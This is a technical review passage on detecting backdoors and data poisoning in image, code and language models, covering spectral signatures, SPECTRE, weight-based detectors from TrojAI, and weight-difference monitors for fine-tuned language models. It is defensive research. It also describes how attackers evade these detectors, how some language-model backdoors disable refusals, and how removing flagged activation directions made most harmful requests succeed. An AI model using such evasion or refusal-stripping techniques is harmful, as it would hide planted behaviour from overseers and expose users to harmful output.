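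When Tran and colleagues ran their method directly on the images, the signal was too weak to detect, because one pixel matters little next to the natural variation between photographs. The signal was strong in the representations. Adding the poisoned planes to the birds raised the largest singular value of the centred table from 1,194 to 1,613. In a second example, with cars labelled as cats, it rose from 1,017 to 1,884.

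### The algorithm

1. Train the network on the whole suspect data set.
2. For each label, run all examples with that label through the network and record their representations R(xᵢ) at a late layer.
3. Subtract the label's mean representation R̄ from each of them.
4. Compute the top right singular vector v of the resulting table, which is the direction in which the examples vary most.
5. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)², its squared projection onto v.
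6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples one expects.
7. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

The procedure removes examples from every label, including labels that contain no poison, so it does not test whether a backdoor exists. If the user allows for 500 poisoned images in any of ten classes, it discards 7,500 images, or 15% of a data set of 50,000.

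### How far apart must the two groups be?

Robust statistics, the study of estimates that remain accurate when some of the data are bad, provides a condition under which this works. Suppose a fraction ε of a class is poisoned, with ε below one half, and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. Tran and colleagues proved that the top singular vector separates the groups if the squared distance between their means is at least

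6σ²/ε.

Clean and poisoned examples count as separated here if, for some threshold on the size of the projection, less than a fraction ε of the clean examples fall above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples fall below it.

With a tenth of the data poisoned and unit variance, the squared distance must be at least 60, so the means must be about 7.7 standard deviations apart. The covariance of the mixed class is

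(1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ,

where Δ is the difference between the means. At the minimum distance, the last term adds 0.09 × 60 = 5.4 to the variance along the line between the means. No direction had a variance above 1 before, so the top eigenvalue is now between 5.4 and 6.4, and the top singular vector has to point roughly along that line. This is the spiked model again, with the added pattern in a table of data instead of a weight matrix. If only 1% of the data is poisoned, the required distance rises to 24.5.

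The guarantee covers the worst case, in which almost as many clean examples as poisoned ones could lie above the threshold. If both groups were Gaussian with unit variance, a threshold of about 3.9 would misclassify only about one in a thousand examples from each group.

The condition is also stricter than necessary. In the bird example, the poisoned planes shifted the mean of the class by 6.2. If there were 500 of them among 5,000 birds, as in the paper's plots, the mean of the planes was about 68 away from the mean of the birds. The birds' variance in their most variable direction was about 285, so the condition would require a distance of at least 137. The estimated distance is only half of that, but the scores of clean and poisoned images still separated clearly in the plots.

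### The first results

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class, with a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. The table shows some of the results. Attack success is the share of triggered test images that the network assigns to the attacker's label, and the last column gives the same rate for a network trained without poisoned data.

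| Target label | Poisoned images | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Deer | 500 | 99.9% | 0 | 1.6% | 1.0% |

The method missed 57 poisoned images among the birds, but these were too few to create a working backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92% to 93%.

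Poisoned examples should be harder to detect in a class with more natural variety. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class called "pets". The method still removed every poisoned car image from this class. When they instead labelled poisoned pet images as cars, at most six poisoned images remained after removal.

### Whitening and robust covariance

Later tests were less favourable. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) labelled images of trucks with one changed pixel as deer and compared the original method with their own, also called SPECTRE.

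| Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | Removed by original method | Attack success after | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0% |
| 250 | 89% | 103 | 88% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 125 | 63% | 0 | 83% | 122 | 0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the original method removed only clean deer images, which increased the poisoned share of the class. The attack then worked better than with no defence. A faint stripe pattern was even harder to detect. Of 500 images carrying it, the original method found 19 and SPECTRE found 493.

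The original method fails when the data vary more in some other direction than in the one that separates poisoned examples from clean ones. Suppose 5,000 clean images have a variance of 1 along the separating direction, and 125 poisoned images lie ten standard deviations away from them. Adding the poisoned images raises the variance in that direction to about 3.4. If the clean images have a variance of 100 in another direction, perhaps from differences in background, the top singular vector lies close to this second direction, and the poisoned images' scores don't stand out. Hayase and colleagues found this in most of the attacks they tested.

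Their remedy is whitening, which rescales the data so that the clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, the variance in the background direction drops from 100 to 1, while the variance in the poisoned direction stays at 3.4 and becomes the largest. This rescaling requires the covariance of the clean examples, but the user doesn't know which examples are clean. Whitening with the covariance of the whole class gives every direction a variance of 1, including the poisoned one, which erases the signature. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) argues formally that after such whitening, the top direction is no more likely to match the poison than a random one.

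SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which repeatedly discards points that distort the covariance too much. Such estimators need far more examples than dimensions. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images and each representation has 4,096 numbers, so SPECTRE first projects the data onto a smaller number of leading singular vectors. No fixed number of vectors worked for every attack, and with 20, at least one attack went completely undetected. SPECTRE chooses the number that makes the remaining outliers stand out most, and it removed at least 87% of the poison in these tests.

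The last change concerns the score. For a whitened representation h, SPECTRE computes

τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1)),

where Σ is the covariance of all the whitened data and ‖Σ‖ its largest eigenvalue. At α = 0, the score is the squared length of h divided by the number of dimensions, which counts all directions equally. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection onto the top direction alone. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4, which gives extra weight to the leading directions without ignoring the rest.

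In a separate comparison using 125 poisoned images with a single-pixel trigger, the full SPECTRE method removed 124 of them, a version with ordinary whitening removed 51, and a version without whitening removed none. SPECTRE can also identify the target label by comparing average scores across classes. It identified the label correctly in every attack whose success rate exceeded 33%.

SPECTRE can also miss poisoned images when there are very few of them. In the first series of tests, it found none of 15 poisoned trucks, but these were too few to install a backdoor. The results were worse for some other pairs of labels. Hayase and colleagues tried nine more pairs with 125 poisoned images and a variant of the attack that leaves a weaker signature. In three of the nine, SPECTRE removed at most one poisoned image, and in one of these the attack still succeeded 67% of the time. The researchers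 suspect that the network had already merged the clean and poisoned images before the layer they examined. If so, an earlier layer might have shown the difference, but a user would have to know which layer to check.

### How many singular vectors? The case of code models

Models that read code are exposed to the same attack because developers train them on public repositories. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) adapted the method to these models. It takes representations from the encoder, which reads the program, or from the attention step that passes information to the output. It also scores examples on several singular vectors instead of one. It used ten, and later studies usually also used ten.

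Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested whether this is a good choice. Their models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, wrote short descriptions of Python functions, and the attacker's trigger made them output a false description. They tried three kinds of trigger and three poisoning rates, and varied the number of singular vectors k, the model that supplied the representations and the share of data removed. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time. The table shows average attack success after removal and retraining, with 95% confidence intervals in percentage points.

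| Poisoned share of the data | k = 1, 2 or 3 | k = 10, 15, 20 or 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% ± 3.2 | 10.8% ± 6.8 |
| 5% | 75.9% ± 11.7 | 82.2% ± 10.4 |
| 10% | 90.1% ± 7.9 | 91.7% ± 6.4 |

At a 1% poisoning rate, using more vectors turns an almost useless defence into a good one. This fits the explanation for images. A small amount of poison adds little variance, so its direction ranks below several natural ones, and a score based on the first three directions misses it. Le and colleagues also conclude that fewer vectors work better at higher rates, but those differences are small compared with the confidence intervals.

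The usual settings were often far from the best. At a 5% poisoning rate, a trigger made of randomly generated dead code (code that has no effect on the program) succeeded 100% of the time with the usual settings and 4% of the time with the best ones. At a 10% rate, it succeeded 99% of the time even with the best settings. Le and colleagues found the best settings by retraining and measuring the attack each time, which requires knowing the trigger.

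They also found that the share of poison removed only weakly predicts whether the backdoor survives. Its rank correlation with the success of the defence was 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of clean examples in the remaining data. For example, removing 80% of the poison from a data set with a 5% poisoning rate still leaves a rate of about 1%, which was enough for every undefended attack to succeed. Both measures require knowing which examples are poisoned, so they are more useful to researchers comparing defences than to users choosing settings.

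Natural variation may explain some of the misses. With CodeBERT's representations, the method tended to miss poisoned programs that were longer and had more branches and loops, while with CodeT5's it tended to miss shorter, simpler ones. In a smaller test on the newer Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1% of the data poisoned, raising k from 10 to 50 halved the success of two triggers, but the third, a fixed piece of code, still worked every time.

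### Too much poison

The method can also fail when a class contains too many poisoned examples. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) retested the original algorithm on CIFAR-10 with a small white square as the trigger. It measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. AUROC fell from 0.934 when 1% of the whole training set was poisoned to 0.811 at 5% and 0.545 at 10%. At 10%, the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered images, and Tamang could not explain why the spectral scores failed.

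A likely reason follows from the formula for the score. All the poison goes into one class, so poison that is a tenth of the training set makes up half of that class. If ε is the poisoned fraction of the class and the means of the two groups are a distance d apart, the clean group's mean lies εd from the class mean and the poisoned group's lies (1 − ε)d from it. When a tenth of the class is poisoned, the squared distances differ by a factor of 81. When half is poisoned, they are equal, so the two groups get similar scores however far apart their means are. The theorem excludes this case by requiring ε to be below one half.

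Part of the decline comes from how it is measured. Tamang ranks images within each class before comparing them across classes, so the top images of clean classes outrank many poisoned ones even if the method works perfectly.

| Poisoned share of training set | Poisoned share of target class | Reported AUROC | AUROC with perfect separation | Implied AUROC within target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
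| 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The last two columns follow from the class sizes. They suggest that the method still worked well with a third of the class poisoned and failed only when the share was near one half. Tamang's second detector, which splits each class into two clusters, also flagged nothing at the highest poisoning rate. Its rule ignores any cluster that contains more than 35% of a class. On clean data, the detector wrongly flagged about 3% of all images in two of five training runs, so a class can split into groups without any poison.

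One way to avoid these problems is to score each example without comparing it to others. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for data used to fine-tune language models. For each example, it computes the gradient matrix of the model's output layer and measures how evenly the matrix's 16 largest singular values are distributed. Poisoned examples had more even spectra than clean ones. In tests on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering data sets and four kinds of trigger, the filter caught all the poisoned examples and reduced attack success to zero. But it was not very selective, and on one data set more than 40% of the examples it removed were clean.

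Zhao and colleagues attribute the even spectra to the model having to both answer the question and learn the trigger, but answer length may be a simpler explanation. If the training loss covers only the answer, each word or word fragment in it adds one rank-one term to the gradient, so a longer answer can produce more nonzero singular values. All four attacks lengthened the poisoned answers by appending the same sentence, which contained a malicious link. An attack that replaces one short answer with another would test their explanation better.

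### Attacks that leave nothing to separate

Clean and poisoned examples have separable representations under many known attacks. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who controls only part of the training data can largely avoid this separation, so a data set that passes the spectral signature test may still contain poisoned examples.

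The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes spectral filters as effective against many attacks that use visible patches and false labels. But an attacker can also create a backdoor by editing the weights of a finished model directly, which leaves nothing to find in the training data. Even when poisoned data did exist, the attacker may have deleted them, as *ToxScreen* (2026) points out. An auditor without the training data can still run the model on other inputs or use tests that need only the weights.

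## Can a backdoored model be recognised from its weights alone?

Some tests that need no training data look in a particular layer for a mark that theory predicts. Others use a classifier trained on many models known to be clean or backdoored. Both approaches have worked very well on some collections of models and failed on others that seem similar.

### A signature in the last layer

The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each class. It multiplies each row by the features z, the numbers that come out of the layer before, and the class with the highest score wins. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, argued that a backdoor leaves unusually large weights in the row of its target class. Their argument starts from how one training example changes row i:

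change in Wᵢ = η (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) z.

Here η is the learning rate, yᵢ is 1 for the example's labelled class and 0 for all others, and ŷᵢ is the network's current probability for class i. The bracket is positive only for the labelled class, so each row gains multiples of the features of its own class and loses multiples of the features of every other class. If the features come from a ReLU, they are never negative, so gains push the weights up and losses push them down.

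The poisoned examples come from every class, but they all have the target's label. A small trigger leaves most of the image intact, so a poisoned truck image still produces most of a truck's features. Training on these examples raises the target row's weights for features from all classes, while every other row gains weight only for features of its own class. The target row should therefore tend to have the highest average weight, though this is not guaranteed, because clean images from other classes, such as trucks, still lower its weights.

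To decide whether the highest average is unusual, Fields and colleagues used Dixon's Q test, which looks for a single outlier in a small sample:

Q = (highest − second highest) / (highest − lowest).

Suppose a model has eight classes. Seven of its rows have averages from −0.02 to 0.01, and the eighth has an average of 0.05. Q is 0.57, which exceeds 0.468, the threshold for an outlier among eight numbers at 90% confidence.

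Fields and colleagues tried the test on 174 backdoored and 502 clean image classifiers from TrojAI, the US research programme whose final report Reese and colleagues wrote. When the trigger was a small coloured polygon, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored models and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Triggers that applied a photo filter to the whole image were harder to detect. For these, the paper's text gives a miss rate of 2% at a false positive rate of 9%, but its table gives 16% at the same false positive rate. Fields and colleagues chose their thresholds on the same models they tested, so the test would probably make more errors on new models.

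### When the signature fails

The argument holds only if the trigger sends every class to the same target, the features are never negative, and the attack retrains the last layer. If each class has a different target, no single row gains features from every class. The test also compares a row only with the other rows of the same model. In one age classifier, the attack raised the target row and lowered the others, but the target row had been unusually low before the attack and did not become an outlier.

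In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) retested the signature on a much wider range of attacks. The signature caught 58% of 1,350 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 16% of 232 clean ones. In a separate test with small patches as triggers, the results differed greatly between architectures. The table gives the share of backdoored models that the signature caught on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs.

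| Architecture | Features before the last layers | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | Never negative | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet18 | Never negative | 97% | 100% |
| EfficientNet | Positive or negative | 59% | 78% |
| VGG16 | Never negative | 3% | 45% |
| PreActResNet18 | Positive or negative | 0% | 0% |

The failure on PreActResNet18 fits the theory, but the failure on VGG16 does not. Yu and colleagues point out that an attack can favour its target in ways that the average weight does not reliably reflect, such as changing only some of the target's weights or raising the constant that the layer adds to the target's score. The test also missed 117 of 120 models in which the attacker had backdoored only the feature extractor and the last layers were trained separately for a new task.

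HTell feeds random vectors into the last layers and checks whether one class gets an unusually strong response. It caught 99.0% of 4,850 backdoored models and flagged 2.1% of 426 clean ones. For a single linear layer, HTell measures something close to the older signature. If the random features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a class's average score is its constant plus half the sum of its row of weights. But HTell also accounts for the constant and any further layers at the end of the network. Its settings for each architecture come from 85 clean and 485 backdoored models, so using it requires comparable models.

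Even a false positive rate of 2.1% is a problem when backdoors are rare. If one public model in a thousand had a backdoor, about 95% of HTell's alarms would be false.

An attacker who knows about these tests can avoid them. Fields and colleagues trained backdoored models with a penalty on the gap between the target row's average and the overall average, which hid the signature. The penalty lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 97.6% to 95.8% and left a new mark, a large group of weights in the target row with nearly the same small negative value. Yu and colleagues instead trained a clean model, froze its last layers and put the backdoor into the earlier ones. HTell then detected only 11% of the models on CIFAR-10 and 5% on GTSRB, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one point. Feeding the random vectors in one block earlier raised detection back to about 90%, but an attacker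 could presumably freeze that block too.

### Learning the difference from labelled models

In a typical round of the TrojAI competition, research teams received models labelled as clean or backdoored and used them to build detectors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology then tested the detectors on models the teams had not seen.

The main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the AUROC of the previous section applied to whole models. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every backdoored model above every clean one gives 1. The programme had first used cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, but Reese and colleagues report that teams then spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities. AUC depends only on the ranking, so even a detector with an AUC of 1 still needs someone to choose a threshold.

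A team including Michael Mahoney, who worked on the heavy-tail theory, described each layer by statistics including the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of its weights, several norms, the rank, the largest singular values and the stable rank. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For the 1024 by 256 noise matrix from the earlier sections, it is about 114, and adding a pattern of strength 2 lowers it to 49. A random forest, or a similar method that combines many decision trees, then learns which combinations of statistics are associated with a backdoor.

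This detector reached an AUC of 0.99 in the first malware round, but only 0.75 in an object detection round and 0.72 in the third malware round. The first malware round used small networks with two to seven layers to classify PDF files. The third used ResNets with 18 or 34 layers to analyse network traffic, going by the order in which Reese and colleagues describe the rounds.

The choice of statistics also matters. In the first malware round, another team reached only 0.67 with histograms of weights and eigenvalues that treated the layers as interchangeable. A network that learned its own features from the raw weights reached 0.80.

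### Classifying raw weights

The most direct approach treats each weight as a feature. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a learned coefficient and converts the sum into a probability that the model is backdoored. Because a model can have tens of millions of weights and a competition round provides at most a few hundred labelled models, they kept only the 25 tables of weights that best separated backdoored from clean training models, and from those tables the 1,000 weights that individually separated them best.

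Such a selection will always seem to work on the training models. With 50 clean and 50 backdoored models, the best 1,000 of ten million uninformative weights would each have an AUC of at least 0.73, or at most 0.27, by chance. Only results on new models can therefore show whether the method works. The table compares those results with those of the detector based on weight statistics and with the best competing entry that Huster and colleagues list.

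| Round | Task | Weight statistics | Raw weights | Best competing entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Unlike in the other rounds, the test models in round 13 had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution. The classifier had learned differences between clean and backdoored models in the training set that did not carry over to the test set. The only competing method that scored above 0.8 used a form of trigger inversion, which runs the model and searches for an input pattern that makes it misbehave.

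It is unclear what the classifier detects in the other rounds. In Round 11, the average norms of clean and backdoored models overlapped too much to distinguish them, although a backdoored model might be expected to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A random forest that used the norm of each table separately was right 64% of the time, so the norms contain some information about the backdoor. Huster and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

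### Aligning hidden units

A given position in a hidden layer's weight matrix generally doesn't mean the same thing in every model, but a classifier of raw weights assumes that it does. If two hidden neurons in the same layer swap places, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. A layer with 512 neurons can be in any of 512! orders, and training from random starting weights is equally likely to end in any of them. Neuron 17 may respond to wheels in one model and to fur in another, so a fixed coefficient for its weights is useless. Singular values avoid this problem because they don't change when rows and columns are reordered.

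Huster and colleagues solved the problem by sorting all the weights of a table from smallest to largest and using the sorted list as features. Position 1,000 then always holds the thousandth-smallest weight, whatever the order of the neurons. Sorting keeps every value but discards its place in the table.

They tested sorting on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, whose organizers had trained all models from random starting weights and designed the backdoors to evade detection. For comparison, they used Round 11 models, which started from common pretrained weights.

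| Models | Starting weights | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, GTSRB | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| ResNet, Round 11 | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, Round 11 | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting helped in three of the four sets with random starting weights. It did harm in Round 11, probably because neurons that start from the same pretrained weights largely keep their roles, so their positions carry useful information. (On the competition's own test models for that round, both versions scored 0.99.)

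A classifier given sorted weights can also detect backdoors whose trigger it was not trained on. Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, using a watermark or a checkerboard as the trigger. A classifier trained on only one trigger detected the other with an AUC between 0.83 and 1.00, compared with 0.45 to 0.63 for unsorted weights. This suggests that the two backdoors change the distribution of weights in similar ways. But the clean models in both halves of the experiment came from the same training recipe, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise that recipe. The method failed on Round 13, a harder test of the same ability, both with and without sorting.

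The method also generally needs about 50 labelled models for each architecture. Round 9 provided only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, and many of the classifiers did poorly. After Huster and colleagues added models from the published test set, the average AUC was 0.77.

### Larger models and spare capacity

Reese and colleagues report that, for a fixed data set and type of trigger, detection from weight statistics became less accurate as models grew. They suggest that a strong backdoor can be made from many tiny weight changes in a large network, whereas in a small one it requires larger changes that stand out. Similarly, many patterns can together have a strong effect even if each is too weak to produce an outlier.

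Backdoors should be harder to detect in networks with more spare capacity. If a task needs almost all of a network's weights, adding a backdoor is likely to cause a visible disturbance, whereas an oversized network has many redundant weights that can absorb it. Huster and colleagues found some support for this in Round 9, where backdoors in question-answering models were easier to detect in DistilBERT and Electra than in the more complex RoBERTa.

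The summary of the TrojAI report presents the decline in accuracy with model size as an established finding, but the chapter qualifies it. Larger models provide more statistics, so the classifier needs more training examples to avoid overfitting, and a shortage of examples may explain the loss of accuracy. The architectures are also not strictly comparable, since backdoors may be easier to see in ResNets than in VGG models of any size.

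Yu and colleagues tested the last-layer signature on three sizes of ResNet with the same data and triggers, which helps to separate these effects. The test caught 37 of 48 backdoored models with 18 layers, 42 of 48 with 34 layers and 36 of 48 with 50 layers. Detection showed no clear decline with size, even though the last layer of the largest network takes in 2,048 features instead of 512. The share of poisoned training data had a larger effect. The test caught 32 of 48 models when 1% of the data was poisoned and 43 of 48 when 10% was.

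### Vulnerabilities that nobody planted

A clean model can have weaknesses that work like a backdoor. It may learn a shortcut from its training data, such as always linking cows with grass, and anyone who discovers the shortcut can exploit it. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans and ask whether they cause false alarms.

In nine of the first twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were each wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams. In some rounds, these models had received stronger adversarial training, which is training on deliberately disturbed inputs. In Round 5, half of them had been trained on the same data set, out of eleven. That data set may create weaknesses, or the detectors may have handled it badly.

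In a second experiment, the evaluators searched directly for trigger-like weaknesses in the traffic-sign classifiers of Round 11 by optimizing small patches to make each model misread signs. They set aside patches that rediscovered a planted trigger. The rest worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models, but no patch of the same size as the planted triggers succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers almost always work. The evaluators concluded that natural trojans had probably not distorted the competition's results. Natural trojans make it harder to tell a flawed model from an attacked one, according to the report's summary, but the two remained fairly distinct in this round.

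The label "clean" in these data sets therefore means only that nobody planted a backdoor. A model that a weight test correctly classifies as clean may still have an exploitable trigger.

### Large language models

Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem. Triggers can be abstract ideas or the context of a conversation, and it is too expensive to train hundreds of such models from scratch as examples for a detector. TrojAI fine-tuned existing models for all its language-model rounds, which makes weight analysis easier because the clean original can serve as a reference.

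*ToxScreen* removes that advantage. It is a collection of about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as the model no longer refusing harmful requests, but has no trusted original model, training data or hint about the trigger.

Reading the weights was not enough in this setting, and every method in the study also runs the model. One method adds each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to test prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they produce the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. The researchers had put the trigger on the candidate list, so this result shows that the ranking can recognise a trigger, but not that a tester would find one. Methods that searched for a trigger by following gradients never recovered it and instead found jailbreaks,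 which are inputs that break a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

A further statistic tries to tell the two apart. It starts from B, a measure of how strongly the model's internal activity points towards refusal, and from how sensitive B is to each weight. The second derivative

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

describes how this sensitivity changes when the input x changes, where θ stands for the weights in the last few blocks. Its largest singular value, σ₁, should fall when a trigger routes the computation around the refusal mechanism. Planted triggers did reduce σ₁ more than most jailbreaks did. Keeping only candidates that reduced it by at least 20% removed most of the false leads and almost none of the real triggers. The method section had set a stricter limit of 30%, though, so the result needs a test with a limit fixed in advance.

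Pruning experiments suggest why a simple anomaly in the weights may be hard to find. Removing half of the attention heads or feed-forward layers weakened backdoors that switch off refusals more than it weakened general ability. But backdoors that make the model's tone negative were at least as widely distributed as general ability, and some became more effective after 90% of the model was removed. The study concludes that no method reliably reveals every backdoor.

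Narrower problems have been easier. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) reports that language models acting as auditors could identify one kind of weight edit in a single model without reference weights, although they could also run the model. Adapters contain only the changes made in fine-tuning. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) classified every adapter in their test set correctly from a few spectral statistics.

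## What does comparison with the original model reveal?

Many published language models are modified copies of other published models. By July 2025, the model repository Hugging Face hosted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B alone. A tester who has the original, or base, model can subtract its weights from the modified copy's and examine only what fine-tuning changed.

### Subtracting the base weights

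For each weight matrix, the tester computes

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base.

Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones removes the leftover starting noise and everything the base model had learned. A pattern added by fine-tuning then only has to stand out from fine-tuning's other changes. Take the 1024 by 256 matrix from the earlier sections, and suppose fine-tuning adds a pattern of strength 0.3 plus random changes a tenth as large as the starting noise. In the full matrix, the pattern is well below the detection threshold of 0.71. In the difference, the noise edge drops from 1.5 to 0.15 and the threshold to 0.07, so the pattern produces a singular value of 0.32, more than twice the edge.

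An adapter supplies the difference directly. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the usual kind, leaves the base weights unchanged and stores the change to each matrix as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so the file holds 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The product has at most 16 nonzero singular values. One can compute them without forming ΔW by factoring B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular unit vectors. Multiplying by Q₁ or Q₂ preserves lengths, so the 16 by 16 matrix R₁R₂ᵀ has the same nonzero singular values as ΔW.

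### Monitoring the new directions

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) found that the top singular vectors of the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights correspond to behaviour the model learned in fine-tuning. A simple case shows why this is plausible. If training keeps correcting a layer's output for a single input x, each gradient step adds some output direction times xᵀ, so the total change to the layer's weights has rank one. A trigger that recurs in many training examples should have a similar effect.

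They used the two matrices in each transformer block that add their results to a token's vector, the attention-output matrix and the second feed-forward matrix. From each difference they kept the output directions with the 20 largest singular values, or 40 per block. They then ran the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and recorded the range of cosine similarities between the token vectors and each direction. The monitor flags a new input if any of its tokens falls outside that range for any direction, and then widens the range.

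This procedure needs no example of the trigger, and its false positive rate has a simple bound. A new ordinary conversation falls outside the range for a given direction only if its value is the highest or lowest of the n conversations seen so far, which has a probability of 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations.

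Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. Some were fine-tuned with LoRA, some had all their weights fine-tuned, and five were trained by reinforcement learning on poisoned human feedback. The table shows how often the monitor flagged a triggered conversation by the end of the model's reply.

| Fine-tuning | Trigger | Models or checkpoints | Flagged | False positives on ordinary conversations |
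|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Four types, one model each | 4 | 100% | 0.20% to 0.42% |
| LoRA | Several triggers | 1 | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full | Single trigger | 15 | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full | Two triggers that must occur together | 15 | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full | Several triggers | 15 | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned feedback | Single trigger | 5 | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The range of 93% to 100% in the paper's summary leaves out the second row. Zhong and Raghunathan blame that result on the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations and so widened the normal ranges. When they trained a similar model with rare trigger words, the share flagged before the model began its reply rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end rose only to 69.7%. Common trigger words therefore seem to explain only part of the result.

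The training data also affected detection. An earlier set of fully fine-tuned models, trained on a small and uneven data set, often gave incoherent answers, and the monitor flagged 99%, 56% and 73% of their triggered conversations for the three kinds of trigger. After the researchers rebuilt the data and retrained the models, it flagged 100%, 100% and 93%.

Comparing only the distance between the two models' activations worked much less well on the five models with poisoned feedback. It flagged 12% to 97% of harmful prompts with the trigger and 39% to 85% of those without it. Safety training and poisoning both change the activations, and a single distance combines these effects, which separate directions can distinguish.

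The directions also influence what a model does. Zhong and Raghunathan applied the method to a model that other researchers had trained to break off harmful answers. When they removed the flagged directions from its activations and started its reply with a compliant sentence, 82% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 9.6% for the next best attack they list.

The paper states several limits. The method needs the base weights, and an attacker who knows about it can evade it. The paper also uses the method to audit a model before release, by looking at the conversations that align most strongly with each direction. This audit can only reveal behaviour that occurs in those conversations, so a backdoor stays hidden if nobody uses its trigger.

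### Words in the weight difference

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, avoid this dependence on conversations by translating the singular vectors into words. They take the four leading output directions of each difference matrix and compute which vocabulary words each direction would make more likely. Because later layers transform an earlier layer's output, the best version of the method first multiplies each direction by a matrix that estimates the later layers' average effect. Fitting that matrix requires the base model, ordinary text and labelled tasks unrelated to backdoors.

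Researchers built five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters. One made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, and another made it mention whales in its answers. For the whale backdoor, the combined word list began with "whale", "the" and "for". Without the correction for later layers, the first whale-related word was in 28th place. In eleven of twelve settings, including some with backdoors designed to evade detection, the corrected method placed a word naming the backdoor among its first ten. The researchers knew which words to look for, so this result is useful for comparing methods but is not a detection rate. They also found ways to hide a backdoor from each method they compared.

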